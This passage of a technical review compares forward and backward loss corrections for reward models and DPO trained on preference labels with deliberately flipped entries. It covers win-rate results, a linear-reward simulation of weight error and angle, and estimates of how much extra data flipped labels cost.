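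Backward correction's unbounded loss probably contributes to its uneven results for reward models, since three training passes give a large network time to memorize flipped labels. Pan and colleagues used a small network on top of a language model's internal representation and stopped training when validation results no longer improved. This should limit memorization, which would explain why backward correction did better in their experiments. But the explanation is incomplete, because backward correction also worked well for Wang and colleagues, even though they trained their DPO models for three passes. No published experiment seems to compare the two corrections while varying only the number of passes.

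Label errors already in the data could explain why both corrections sometimes help without added flips. They can't explain why one correction beats the other on the same data, unless the better one used an assumed error rate closer to the actual total.

The tasks and measures also differ. A sentiment classifier scores one simple quality, GPT-5 judges whole answers, and R² depends on how confident the model is as well as which answer it prefers. Using an AI judge instead of people seems to matter less. When three people judged answers to 100 of the dialogue prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiment, they also preferred forward-corrected DPO to standard DPO, but by 5 points, compared with 9 when GPT-5 judged.

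A fairly small experiment could settle much of this by flipping labels at a known rate, giving both corrections that rate, and comparing them after one pass over the data and after several, with repeated runs. Published results show that backward correction can help DPO considerably and that label smoothing is a poor substitute for it for DPO, but they don't show which correction is better for a reward model trained on deliberately flipped labels.

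### Reward gaps and the price in data

A higher win rate doesn't show that the learned gaps are right. Luo and colleagues' method, which reduces the influence of labels that the model contradicts, won 55% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, even when 30% of its training labels were flipped. With no added flips, it won 53%. A method can't recover more about the original labels than those labels contain, so some of its advantage must come from something other than recovering them. Its accuracy on the original preferences fell slightly.

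Luo and colleagues came closest to measuring gap recovery in a simulation with linear rewards, where the true weights are known. They averaged the results over flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tuned every method on clean validation data. The weight error is the distance between the learned and true weight vectors, divided by the length of the true vector. The angle between the two vectors measures the error in direction.

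| Training | Weight error | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.16 | 9° |
| Flipped labels, usual training | 0.63 | 22° |
| Flipped labels, backward correction | 0.41 | 22° |
| Flipped labels, forward correction | 0.39 | 21° |

The corrections restored the size of the weights but barely changed their direction. Weights that are 22 degrees off can't have an error below about 0.37, so both corrections came close to the best possible length for that direction. If the averages are treated as a single case, usual training left the weights at roughly two fifths of their true length. The result agrees with Li and Duan's theory for linear models. Forward correction was slightly more accurate than backward correction, as large-sample theory also predicts.

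When no labels were flipped, correction increased the weight error from 0.16 with usual training to 0.31 with forward correction and 0.45 with backward correction, because the corrected losses still used a nonzero flip rate.

The same simulation offers indirect evidence of how much more data flipped labels require. Flipping should multiply the error on near-even comparisons by 1/(1 − 2f), which averages 2.6 over the four flip rates. In the simulation, the angle was about 2.6 times as large with flipped labels as with clean ones, and the weight error of backward correction was 2.5 times as large. The close match may be partly coincidence, because flipping removes more information from one-sided comparisons than from near-even ones, and a penalty on large weights limits the errors at high flip rates.

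There is much less evidence on both questions for language models. PrivDPO's larger margins, described earlier, suggest that backward correction restores some of the lost size, but nobody knows the true reward gaps between real answers. Researchers could get around this by using a large reward model to define the true rewards and generate the labels, then comparing its gaps with the learned ones.

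No published experiment with language models seems to test whether training on 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many flipped labels matches training on clean ones. In the movie-review experiment, robust DPO with 10,000 labels at f = 0.4 matched training on 10,000 clean labels, although by the formula for close pairs those flipped labels are equivalent to only about 400 clean ones. The experiment can't test the formula because, most likely, a few hundred clean labels would have been enough for such a simple task. Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment would be a better starting point, since flips clearly lowered the win rate there. By the formula, their 19,852 labels at f = 0.3 are equivalent to about 3,200 clean ones, so a run on 3,200 clean labels would show whether the formula is about right.
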